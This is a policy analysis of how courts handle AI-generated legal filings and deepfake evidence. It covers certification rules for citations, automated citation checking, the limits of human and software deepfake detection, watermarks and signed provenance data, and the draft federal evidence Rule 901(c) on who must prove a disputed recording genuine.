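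Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown made the main case against the new orders in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023). Grossman is a lawyer who studies legal technology, Grimm is a retired federal judge and Brown is a computer scientist. They argue that Rule 11 and lawyers' professional duties already forbid filing invented cases, whatever tool produced them. They add that the orders differ from judge to judge, define AI poorly, may make lawyers reveal how they prepared a case, and could discourage useful technology. They want courts to warn the public about AI's risks instead.

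Several courts have since agreed. Neither the federal court for eastern Virginia nor any of its judges has a standing order on AI in filings, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026). In June 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema confirmed that the court's Alexandria division doesn't plan any, but said that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. The Civil Justice Council's working group concluded in July that existing duties were "sufficient" for lawyers' pleadings and arguments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026). In an October 2026 guide, New York's courts don't require lawyers to disclose AI use but tell them to verify every citation and document it, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

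The complaint about scattered orders is well founded. Baylson asked about AI in general, while Arteaga asked about generative AI, passage by passage, so a lawyer with cases before both had to follow two rules in the same district. In Australia, the Law Society's May 2026 list has 19 documents from courts and tribunals. Williams, Roe and colleagues (2026) warn lawyers to watch for differences between them in *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?*.

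Florida's supreme court accepted this complaint but still saw a use for a certificate. Several of the state's judicial circuits had issued their own disclosure and certification orders, which the court called reasonable but a "patchwork". When it adopted the state-wide promise, it also barred local courts from imposing AI disclosure or certification rules. According to the court's commentary, the main reason for the amendment was uniformity. A single state-wide rule largely answers the objection about confusion, though a lawyer who works in several states still has to learn several rules.

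The best reply to the claim that certificates add nothing is that a specific promise makes a breach easier to prove. A judge who acts under Rule 11 without a request from the opponent may have to find bad faith or something close to it, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot can deny either. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco had to infer extreme recklessness from years of warnings. If Reeves, the lawyer, had signed a statement that he had opened each case, the judge could have found that he knew the statement was false. Signing a statement he knew was false could also breach the professional rule against knowing falsehoods.

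Under Florida's wording, a failed search and a request for the missing case are usually enough to show that the signer broke the promise, but not that she lied, since she may have believed the case was real. A promise about what she did, such as "I opened every case I cite", is harder to check because the court has to find out whether she opened them, but if she didn't, she was dishonest. A short form could include both promises, and would take almost no extra effort for a filer who had done the work.

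The Fifth Circuit had to ask Hersh whether she had used AI and how she had checked her brief. The certificate requirement that the court rejected in 2024 would have made her answer those questions when she filed.

The redundancy objection is also weaker for people without lawyers, who account for most of the US decisions on invented citations. Rule 11 applies to them in federal court, but lawyers' professional duties don't, and many have never heard of either. A sentence above the signature line may be the only warning they get. The Civil Justice Council recommended urgent work on guidance for them but left open whether they should have to make a declaration. It noted in its interim report that they might ignore one.

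### Does signing change what filers do?

No published study appears to compare fabricated citations before and after a court began requiring a certificate. Individual cases show only that some people sign a certification or make a promise and still file fabricated citations. The signature on the *Mata* brief was itself a certification under Rule 11. The lawyer in Alabama's supreme court promised not to cite invented cases and broke that promise almost immediately.

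A sworn statement didn't prevent an error in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about a law on political deepfakes. An expert on misinformation drafted a declaration with AI's help and signed it under penalty of perjury, without noticing that it cited two academic articles that didn't exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded his evidence. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), a Texas lawyer cited two non-existent cases although the court's local rules required lawyers to verify anything AI wrote for them. The judge fined him $2,000.

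Cases like these leave out the filers who caught an error after reading the form. Experiments on honesty provide some indirect evidence. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for real money. Ten oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. But the players knew when they were cheating, while most lawyers who file fake citations don't know the citations are fake. An appeal to honesty will therefore help only if it makes those lawyers check their citations.

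Florida is a good place to test certificates directly. Some of its circuits required them before the state-wide rule of June 2026, and others didn't. Researchers could audit a random sample of briefs from both groups, filed before and after that rule. If certificates work, the share of briefs with fabrications should fall more in the circuits that hadn't already required them.

### Supplying links and copies

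Linking to a case makes the filer do part of the checking that she only attests to in a certificate. She normally has to find the case to paste the link, so she would discover if it didn't exist. A chatbot can write a false link too, but a reader can detect it by clicking. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario family dispute, a judge found that links in a lawyer's factum led to unrelated cases or an error page. Ontario's certificate rule had been in force for five months by then, but it hadn't kept the invented cases out of the factum. The links made them easy to find.

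Links also help readers catch invented quotations, which a search by case name misses. Once the opinion is open, a reader can search it for the quoted words in a few seconds. With links, a clerk could have checked most of Hersh's quotations in minutes. Checking for misstated holdings still takes as long as before, because someone has to read the opinion.

The value of requiring links depends on how often readers would otherwise look up the cases themselves. Under the table's assumptions, links cost the filer $100 and save $400 if both the opponent and a court clerk would have looked up all twenty cases. Requiring links saves more than it costs if they would have looked up more than a quarter of the cases, which is likely in a contested motion but less likely in a routine, unopposed request.

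Copies are more expensive. At the $30 per case assumed earlier, attaching all twenty would cost $600, more than the two readers could save. It is better to require copies only of cases that readers can't open for free. New York's federal trial courts have long had a rule of this kind, which requires counsel to give an opponent without a lawyer copies of cited decisions that are available only in computer databases. The copies should come from a recognised database, as *Mata* showed.

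### Checking citations at filing

A court could also run every brief through a citation checker when the filer uploads it. Free Law Project, the non-profit behind the CourtListener database, already offers a service that looks up citations in bulk, but none of the rules described above requires such a check.

The main design choice is what happens when the software can't find a case. Rejecting the brief would be a mistake. If a search fails for just 2% of real cases, as in the earlier example, 33% of briefs with twenty real citations would set off at least one false alarm and be rejected, some on the last day before a deadline. The problem would be worse for lawyers who rely on obscure decisions. When Liu and colleagues tested automated checkers, one wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked.

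A warning would work better. The court would accept the brief, show the filer which citations the software couldn't find, and give her a few days to correct them or supply copies. A flawless brief would have 0.4 false alarms on average, which would cost the filer $12 to answer at $30 per copy. The search adds $2, for a total of $14. The careful lawyer in the earlier example would have dropped her filing if a $600 check were compulsory. Her brief has a 2% chance of containing a fabrication, and the average loss if nobody checks it is $130. If the software catches 95% of fabrications and corrections cost little, the warning prevents about $120 of that loss.

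The warning would also make sanctions simpler. A filer who is told that the court couldn't find a case but leaves it in the brief can't easily claim she had no reason to doubt it. Judges could then sanction her more severely than a filer who corrects the brief the same day, without having to work out what each of them knew.

But filers may stop checking anything the software can't test. A brief whose cases all exist can pass even if every quotation is false and every holding is misstated, and readers may trust it more because it passed. The court should therefore tell everyone exactly what the software checked, and still require filers to confirm that they have read the cases.

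## Can judges, jurors or software tell real material from AI fakes?

A clerk can look up a cited case, but no database lists genuine voicemails, so a court that doubts a recording has to examine it or find out where it came from. People are poor at spotting good fakes, and software often fails on fakes from new generators. Records of how a file came to exist can be much better evidence, but many genuine files don't have them.

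### How well people do

In *The Authentication Illusion*, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The results differed by medium:

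| Medium | Accuracy | What people did too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepted fakes as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepted fakes as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissed genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissed genuine items as fake |

People who score at chance may still favor one answer over the other. Suppose jurors accept 70% of genuine voicemails and 70% of fake ones. If half the voicemails are fake, the jurors are right half the time, but 70% of their mistakes help a forger. With video, most mistakes help a party who wants to discredit real footage. That party benefits from what legal scholars call the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to call genuine evidence fake because everyone knows that fakes exist.

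Legal training gave participants no advantage, so a judge who screens a disputed video only by watching it adds little protection beyond what the jury would provide. But she can do things jurors can't, such as ordering a party to hand over the phone that recorded it.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst. Taking the test made them less confident, but how much confidence each person lost had little to do with how badly they did. The opinion of a juror who is sure that a recording is fake therefore deserves little extra weight in deliberations.

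The finding that people can't reliably tell real material from fakes is safer than the finding that they do worse than chance. If everyone classified all 28 items, the study collected almost 50,000 answers, enough to make even a tiny shortfall statistically significant. But 28 items is a small sample. If the researchers divided them evenly, each medium had only seven, so two or three genuine videos that happened to look odd could have dragged down the whole video score.

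A much smaller experiment gave better results. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people watched clips and judged whether the speaker was the person named. They were right 81% of the time. They accepted 88% of the genuine clips, but also more than a quarter of the fakes. In one set of clips, they caught only 46% of the fakes.

Even 81% accuracy would cause trouble in court, because most recordings there are probably genuine. Suppose parties offer 1,000 recordings, 100 of them fake, and jurors perform as well as these 24 people. They would reject about 74 of the fakes and 108 genuine recordings, so most of the recordings they rejected would be genuine.

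Poor picture quality may also lead people to doubt real videos. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports three online experiments in which both ordinary visual distortions and the small flaws typical of deepfakes made a video's message less credible. Viewers may therefore react to a flaw without knowing what caused it. A tenant who films a leaking ceiling with an old phone could lose credibility because the picture has flaws, even though the video is real.

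### What a trial adds

A trial gives people more information than these experiments did. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), for example, each participant judged two real and two fake videos of public figures, most of them under a minute long. A juror knows who offered a recording and why, and hears witnesses whom lawyers can cross-examine. If three witnesses place the defendant in another city, jurors can doubt the video without noticing anything odd about it.

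Judges sometimes catch a fake by eye. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin describe *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case in which plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a deepfake of a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a nearly motionless face, strange cuts and mannerisms that seemed to repeat. But a case like this comes to light because the fake was bad, so we can't infer much from it about how well judges detect good ones.

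*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material and a person was indicted based on it. The government later had the case dismissed without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the material, but the case shows that a fabrication can get past investigators who have every opportunity to check its background.

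Witnesses are less help in detecting a fake if it has fooled them too. A woman who recognises her brother's voice on a voicemail may be hearing a clone, and cross-examination won't shake her because she believes what she is saying. A fake may even change what a witness remembers. Lawyers have long used video to refresh a witness's memory, and a judge quoted by Thomson Reuters worries that they could now use fake video to corrupt it. The witness's account would then match the video, but that would be no evidence that the video was real.

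So Wang and colleagues' results probably understate how well courts do when there is plenty of other evidence. They apply better to disputes where the recording is nearly the only evidence, such as a threatening voicemail that only one person heard.

A report described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) recommends training judges and jurors. Training could backfire if it only makes people more suspicious. Maura Grossman, the legal technology scholar who opposed special AI orders for filings, told Thomson Reuters that too many warnings could make jurors cynical about all evidence. But she also doesn't want jurors to be left without guidance and invent their own tests. Since people already dismiss genuine video too readily, training should probably focus more on what to ask about a file's origin and less on odd-looking hands and lips.

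### Detection software

Most detectors are AI models. Developers train them on many real and fake examples until they learn statistical differences between the two, such as faint patterns in the pixels, a seam around a swapped face, or lips that don't quite match the sound. The detector gives each new file a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files.

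Detection software looks for traces that AI generators leave, but a new generator may not leave the traces the software learned to find. Messaging apps also compress the videos people send, which removes fine detail that contains many of these traces. Compression also adds flaws that the software may mistake for signs of AI.

Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark of fakes and genuine files that circulated online in 2024. On AUC, a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, freely available detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. A drop that large from a nearly perfect score leaves a detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The exact figures are dated because both generators and detectors have changed since 2024,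 but the cause of the drop remains, since a forger can always choose a newer generator than the detector's developers had.

Detectors can also give different answers when run more than once on the same file, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms*. A party could therefore try several tools and show the court only the result it likes. Courts can reduce that risk by requiring each side to disclose every test it ran.

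To use a detector's result sensibly, a judge needs to know how often the tool is wrong about files like the one in dispute, with similar compression and from a similar device. Independent testing could supply those error rates. Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* reports that the federal government, in its AI Action Plan, asked the US standards agency NIST to consider further developing its deepfake evaluation programme, Guardians of Forensic Evidence.

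Human analysts can use several kinds of evidence, not just a single score. They can check whether shadows agree with the light, compare a recording with others from the same phone, and look for gaps in the file's internal records. But Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports that there are too few analysts to check suspected fakes, so courts can't send every disputed recording to one.

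### False accusations by text detectors

Early text detectors relied heavily on how predictable the words were, since language models tend to choose likely ones. People writing in a second language with a limited vocabulary also tend to choose likely words. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written, but they made few mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders.

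That figure is now out of date. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, the best commercial detector they tested, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on passages of medium length or longer. A free detector did far worse. In the Stanford study of court complaints, changing one detector's settings also greatly changed its results.

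If a court runs every brief through an AI detector, even a good detector will wrongly flag some honest lawyers' work. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would flag 50 of every 10,000 briefs written without AI. Before accusing a lawyer, a court could run the same tool, at the same setting, on briefs the lawyer filed before ChatGPT existed. If the tool flags those too, its result can't support the accusation. Even a correct flag shows only that AI wrote the text, and the recipient usually needs to know whether the citations are real.

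### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system adds to its output while generating it. According to Techdirt's *deepfakes* article collection, Anthropic published details of its text watermark in August 2026, and Google appears to have already been marking Gemini's text in a similar way.

Text watermarks work because a model generates one token at a time and usually has several reasonable choices for each. In a common design, a secret key is used to divide the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured halves. In a passage of 200 tokens, chance alone would put about 100 there, and the probability of 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. Short passages give much weaker evidence. Thirteen out of 20 is the same proportion,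 but chance would produce at least that many about 13% of the time.

Quotations and citations carry hardly any watermark signal, because the model can't vary the words without getting them wrong. Rewording the text also weakens the watermark. A filing by a careful lawyer who had AI tidy up her sentences may carry the same watermark as a filing by someone who invented a case.

Image watermarks are small changes to the pixels, spread across the picture so that enough survives ordinary cropping or compression to be detected. Finding a company's watermark is good evidence that its system produced or altered the image. Finding none proves very little, because heavy editing can remove a watermark and a forger can avoid one by running a freely downloadable model that doesn't add it. A watermarked image may also be a genuine photograph that someone asked an AI tool to change trivially.

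According to Government Technology, Hany Farid, a Dartmouth expert on digital forgery, has suggested that AI companies keep a different kind of record, a fingerprint of every image they generate, with details of when and for whom. A court could then ask a company whether it had generated a particular image. An exact fingerprint would stop matching as soon as a messaging app compressed the image. The companies would need a looser kind that compares how images look, which would produce some false matches. Even if every company says no, the image may still have come from a model running on the forger's own computer.

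### Signed provenance data

Provenance data means records, attached to a file or kept about it, that show how it was made and changed. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and works like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down statements about the file, such as when it was created, with what device or software, and whether AI was involved.
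2. It calculates a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the file's contents.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate identifies the key's owner, often a camera maker or software company.
4. If someone later edits the file in compatible software, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. Anyone can then use free software to check the signatures and recalculate the hash.

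An exact copy of a file keeps its whole provenance record, but a screenshot doesn't, and many apps and websites strip the record when someone uploads the file. Some systems also add a watermark that links to a copy of the record stored online, which helps as long as the watermark survives and somebody maintains the store. If the hash no longer matches, the file has changed since it was signed, but the change may be innocent, such as conversion to another format.

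A valid record is strong evidence that the file hasn't changed since a device or program signed it. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, since a camera will sign a photograph of a fake on a screen. The signing can also go wrong. In 2025 Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera hadn't taken.

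A missing provenance record proves almost nothing, because most genuine recordings never had one and a forger can delete one that reveals AI use. But if a party says a file came straight from a device that signs everything it records, the absence means more, and the party should have to explain what happened to the signature.

### What OpenAI and Meta told the rules committee

On October 15, 2026, the committee that drafts the US federal evidence rules opened its meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she doesn't believe a scientific method for detecting them will exist. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so no single check works on all content, and that watermarks will improve but never be fully reliable. Devin Norder, a product management director at Meta, said that people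 can't tell the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output is quick and cheap to produce. Brinsa, who reports these statements, considers them a prediction rather than proof.

Norder's claim about people fits Wang and colleagues' results well. Anderson's claim is harder to assess. Both panelists work on provenance and know how well labels survive in practice, but their employers also sell or promote the systems that make fakes, and an AI company benefits if courts don't expect it to supply a working detector. Anderson's prediction is plausible for a single image with no background information. If a generator's output has the same statistical properties as real photographs, software can't tell them apart. But a forged exhibit in a lawsuit also has to agree with phone records, images from other cameras and the weather that day, and better image generators don't solve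 that problem for the forger.

The panel also included Farid, V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University, James Horan of NIST, a forensic expert witness, and a specialist from the federal defenders' offices. Press coverage concentrated on the companies. Subrahmanian's earlier published view of current detection is close to the companies' view. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025), which he co-wrote, states that detectors are unreliable and biased, that people are poor judges, and that no foolproof method exists "today", but it does not claim that detection will always be impossible. Farid's fingerprint proposal also relies on records kept by the generator's owner, not on finding traces in the image.

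### Who has the records

If a recording alone isn't enough to show that it is real, courts need evidence about its history. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a claim of fakery under 901(c), a draft rule on deepfakes. By Brinsa's count, at most two of them are about things a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest are about matters such as missing original files, timestamps and who had access.

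People who keep good records can more easily prove that their material is real. Suppose a customer sues a shop after slipping on a wet floor. The shop's security system stores the original footage and logs everyone who opens it. The customer's friend filmed the puddle on a phone, sent her the clip through a messaging app, and has since replaced the phone. Both videos may be genuine, but only the shop can easily prove that its video is. The shop also decides how long to keep footage that might help the customer, unless a court or a legal duty requires it to preserve the file.

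Some of this disadvantage is easy to fix if people know, before any dispute, to keep the original file and the phone. It is harder to fix for someone who films police violence or wrongdoing at work and needs to stay anonymous, because a record that proves where a video came from may also identify whoever filmed it. The report from the University of Colorado Boulder recommends that technology companies make deepfakes easier to detect without exposing such people. A signature that identifies only the camera's manufacturer would help, but a court may still want to question the person who held the camera.

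## Who must prove that a disputed recording is genuine?

In US courts, the party offering a recording must show that it is genuine, but a few sentences of testimony are usually enough. If the other side calls the recording a deepfake, courts disagree about who has to investigate. The federal committee on evidence rules has drafted a rule to settle this, 901(c), but is keeping it in reserve because it has found few cases that need it.

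### How a recording gets into evidence

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the low "sufficient to support a finding" standard described earlier, and Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that meets it. Someone who saw an event can confirm that a video shows it, someone who knows a voice can identify it, and a technician can explain why a recording system gives accurate results. The jury then decides whether the recording is genuine.

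Rule 902 lets a party replace the witness with a signed certificate for some items. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system, such as a shop's security cameras, produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the person certifies that a copy of digital data matches the original, usually by comparing the two files' hashes. These certificates save the shop from sending an employee to court over footage that nobody disputes, but they offer little protection against fakes. Matching hashes show that the file in court is the same as the original, which may itself be fake.

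Witnesses can be mistaken too. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a Virginia federal case about a settlement agreement, the plaintiff offered a recording of a phone call and the defendant said it was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticised this reasoning in a memo for the committee's May 2026 meeting, because a cloned voice can fool people who know the speaker.

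### When one side simply says "deepfake"

In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa woman had received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the man's hand, but police never recovered the device that made the video. The defendant argued that AI could have produced the video. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The woman's testimony was enough to authenticate the video, and the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated it.

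New York's highest court had ruled the other way in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. By four votes to three, the court held that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The furniture in them matched the real room, but the majority gave that little weight because people who make fakes often start from real pictures of a place. It also pointed out that the videos had been in the custody of someone with technical skills.

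The majority was right that matching furniture doesn't show a video is genuine, since anyone with a photograph of a room can put the room in a fake. But the dissenting judges raised the strong objection that if matching details don't count and a challenger needs no evidence, anyone offering a video may have to hire an expert whenever the other side calls it a deepfake. Judge Madeline Singas cited draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach.

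Unsupported claims of tampering can take time and money to answer, even when they fail. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that the casino and the police had inserted words he never spoke into their footage. His main evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. In response, a police systems administrator signed a declaration and the casino's side paid for a forensic report. The judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

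### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

Under the draft that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) sent to its parent committee in May, the party challenging an item must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" by generative AI. If they do, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the judge keeps the item out.

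The opponent has a burden of production, and the proponent then has a burden of persuasion. Hay and Spier's reasoning suggested a similar rule for citations, under which courts presume that a case is real until a search fails to find it.

The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise, so that the proponent has time to respond. The draft covers items supported by a Rule 902 certificate as well as those supported by a witness. Under the committee's explanatory note, testimony from a witness who recognises the voice will not ordinarily be enough once the opponent has made the required showing. The proponent would need further evidence, such as the original phone or the phone company's records.

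The committee's own summary contains a one-word error. It states that once the opponent has shown the item may be a deepfake, "the opponent must prove authenticity", which would require whoever calls a recording fake to then prove it real. The draft itself correctly places that burden on the proponent. Capra's April memo makes the opposite mistake in one place, where it says the proponent must start the challenge.

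#### What counts as enough evidence

The eight facts that Capra proposed in September 2026 as possible support for a challenge are these, according to Brinsa:

- missing or odd metadata (the information stored with a file about when and how a device created it)
- timestamps that don't agree
- unexplained edits or compression flaws
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the item, if they gave someone a chance to tamper with it
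- glitches in the sound or in how it matches the picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

The items on the list differ greatly in strength as evidence. A passport stamp that puts the speaker in another country is good evidence against a recording of him at home. A missing original file is much weaker evidence, because people often replace their phones and messaging apps routinely remove metadata from genuine recordings. A person's use of generative AI is also weak evidence, because more than a billion people use it. If judges treated any one item as enough, opponents could challenge a large share of genuine recordings. Even the jolt in *DeMissie* might count as an unexplained edit, although Capra cites that case as one where the draft could have helped the court.

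The draft's higher standard applies only to generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a phone call spliced with ordinary editing software, which can mislead a court just as badly. The opponent may also have good evidence of tampering without knowing which software was used. The committee chose the narrower wording partly because it didn't want to invite challenges to all the pictures and sound that ordinary AI tools now sharpen or clean up. It has since asked for advice on whether to cover all AI. A better test might be whether someone changed what the recording appears to show, whatever software they used.

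### A voice message in a custody case

Judge Scott Schlegel, who sits on a Louisiana appeals court, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice, fake a threat, and take the recording to any courthouse. He thinks judges would grant her a restraining order "every single time". Judges often grant emergency orders before the accused person can respond, so a rule that applies only once someone challenges a recording would help only at a later hearing.

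Suppose that at a custody hearing, a mother offers a voice message in which the father seems to threaten to take their son abroad. The father says he never left the message. State courts hear custody cases, so the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply directly, but most states have modelled their own evidence rules on them.

Under the current rule, the mother testifies that she received the message and recognises the father's voice, and the judge admits it. The father can deny leaving the message, but if he wants evidence beyond his own testimony, he must pay for an analyst.

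Under the draft, the father needs evidence of fabrication, such as phone records showing no call at that time or proof that he was on a flight. The mother must then produce stronger evidence that the recording is genuine, perhaps by letting an examiner look at her phone. If she has lost the phone, the judge may exclude a genuine recording of a threat.

**Under a rule requiring proof for every recording**, the mother must produce that stronger evidence even if the father has given no reason to doubt the message.

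The draft doesn't make clear whether his sworn denial would be enough. A reasonable person could believe him and conclude that someone faked the message, so on a literal reading he has probably met the standard. But the committee doesn't want a mere claim of fakery to trigger an inquiry, and a judge could treat his denial as one. Accepting the denial as enough would let a dishonest father make an honest mother pay for proof by signing an affidavit, but an honest father may have nothing else to offer. The committee should settle this question in its note, because the situation will probably be the most common one.

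To compare the rules with invented numbers, suppose that parents offer 1,000 voice messages, 100 of them fake, and a witness recognises the voice in each. Under the draft, opponents can make the required showing against 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine messages. If proponents instead have to convince the judge, they succeed with 80% of the genuine messages and 10% of the fakes.

| Rule | Fakes admitted | Genuine messages that need extra proof | Genuine messages excluded |
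|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | 46 | 45 | 9 |
| Proof for every recording | 10 | 900 | 180 |

The draft excludes 54 more fakes than the current rule, but also nine more genuine messages. Requiring proof every time excludes another 36 fakes, but it also excludes another 171 genuine messages and makes 855 more honest parents find extra evidence. Parents could avoid some of that work by agreeing that a message is real, but people fighting over custody may be unwilling to do so.

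The draft looks less attractive when fakes are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were fake, it would keep out about five fakes and ten genuine messages. It also keeps out fewer fakes when opponents can't find evidence. If they could make the showing against only 20% of the original 100 fakes, the draft would keep out 18 of them, down from 54.

Custody cases usually have no jury, so the judge who excludes a message has already heard about it. The higher standard may matter less than in a jury trial, although it still stops the judge from openly relying on a message that the mother couldn't prove was genuine.

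### Evidence that only the other side has

The party disputing a recording often needs the other side's files to make the required showing. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant in California claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-generated and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The judge refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings, but allowed the defendant to argue to the jury that they were fake.

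Capra thought this result "less than ideal", since one aim of the draft is to keep unsupported claims away from juries. But the draft alone could leave such a defendant worse off, because he would need evidence of fabrication to get an inquiry and might need an inspection to find that evidence. The draft's notice provision doesn't help him, because it requires challengers to warn proponents but gives challengers no right to inspect anything.

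Courts could reduce this problem by requiring anyone who offers a recording to explain how they got it and to hand over the original file on request, if it still exists. This would cost far less than proving every recording genuine. Parties in civil cases can often get such files already, but a parent without a lawyer may not know to ask. Bench guidance from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute suggests that judges ask where an item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what supports it. A judge can ask these questions in minutes, even when neither parent has a lawyer.

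### Why the committee is waiting

UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts that Capra could once find no reported cases on deepfake disputes, and that the committee decided in 2025 to keep the text of a rule ready without publishing it for comment. The committee then asked the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, to find out how common such disputes were.

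The Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 of them, or 45%, responded. Only 15 had seen a litigant challenge an image, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of roughly 24 to 28.

The researchers could trace only four of the cases. One was about zooming in on a clip, and in another the challenger's expert report arrived too late. The court's files contained no record of the third dispute. The fourth involved the Texas informant whose fabricated material had led to an indictment. That prosecution was dismissed, and its file contained no ruling on authenticity.

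The survey is good evidence that federal judges rarely have to rule on such challenges, but not that fakes are rare, because a judge who had unknowingly admitted a deepfake would answer "no", just like a judge who had never received one. It also left out state courts, which handle nearly all custody cases and most applications for restraining orders. Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County, California, told NBC News that she thinks AI-made or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. She also knows of no central place where courts record such cases, so nobody can check whether she is right.

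The judges' other survey answers are a stronger reason to have a rule than the number of challenges is. Seventeen judges who had faced a challenge, or thought they might have, described how they handled it. Eight had required some initial showing from the challenger and nine hadn't. Among judges with no experience of such challenges, 82% said they would require an initial showing, but they disagreed about what it should be. Of the 679 who described what they would require, 283 wanted at least minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 240 would accept a good reason for suspicion, and only 22 wanted an expert. A litigant's chance of getting an inquiry may therefore depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

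Judges without experience of a challenge favoured amending the rules by 487 to 402, but only five of the 15 judges with experience favoured it. This might mean that the disputes were easier to handle than people expect, though 15 judges are too few to tell.

In April 2026 Capra argued that the committee had good reason to publish the draft that spring. Even if published then, it couldn't have taken effect before December 2028, and the committee could have withdrawn it if deepfakes remained rare. The members decided to wait and consult experts. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published in August, included proposed changes to evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not the draft of Rule 901(c). The change to Rule 902 concerns the records of Native American tribes.

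The October 15 meeting doesn't appear to have brought the rule closer to adoption. Five days later, Brinsa described it as a working draft that the committee had not approved. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The article cited concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

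Waiting is defensible if the text is ready to use. But rulemaking takes more than two years from publication, so a sudden rise in convincing fakes would leave courts without the rule for most of that time. The committee could use the delay to gather better evidence, for example by asking state family courts to log every suspected fake and what became of it.

### Rival proposals

Grossman and Grimm opposed special AI orders for filings, but in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (2025) they urge the committee to adopt one new rule for evidence that everybody knows AI produced and another for suspected deepfakes. Their deepfake rule would also require the opponent to go first, by offering evidence of fakery that a jury could reasonably accept. The proponent would then have to show that the item's value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect on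 the other side.

This test would let a judge exclude a doubtful recording that could ruin someone's life while admitting an equally doubtful one about a minor point. But it is hard to apply, because a recorded threat is extremely valuable evidence if genuine and worthless if fake, so the judge has to estimate how likely it is to be real anyway. Under the committee's draft, the judge would address that question directly, which makes rulings easier to predict and to appeal.

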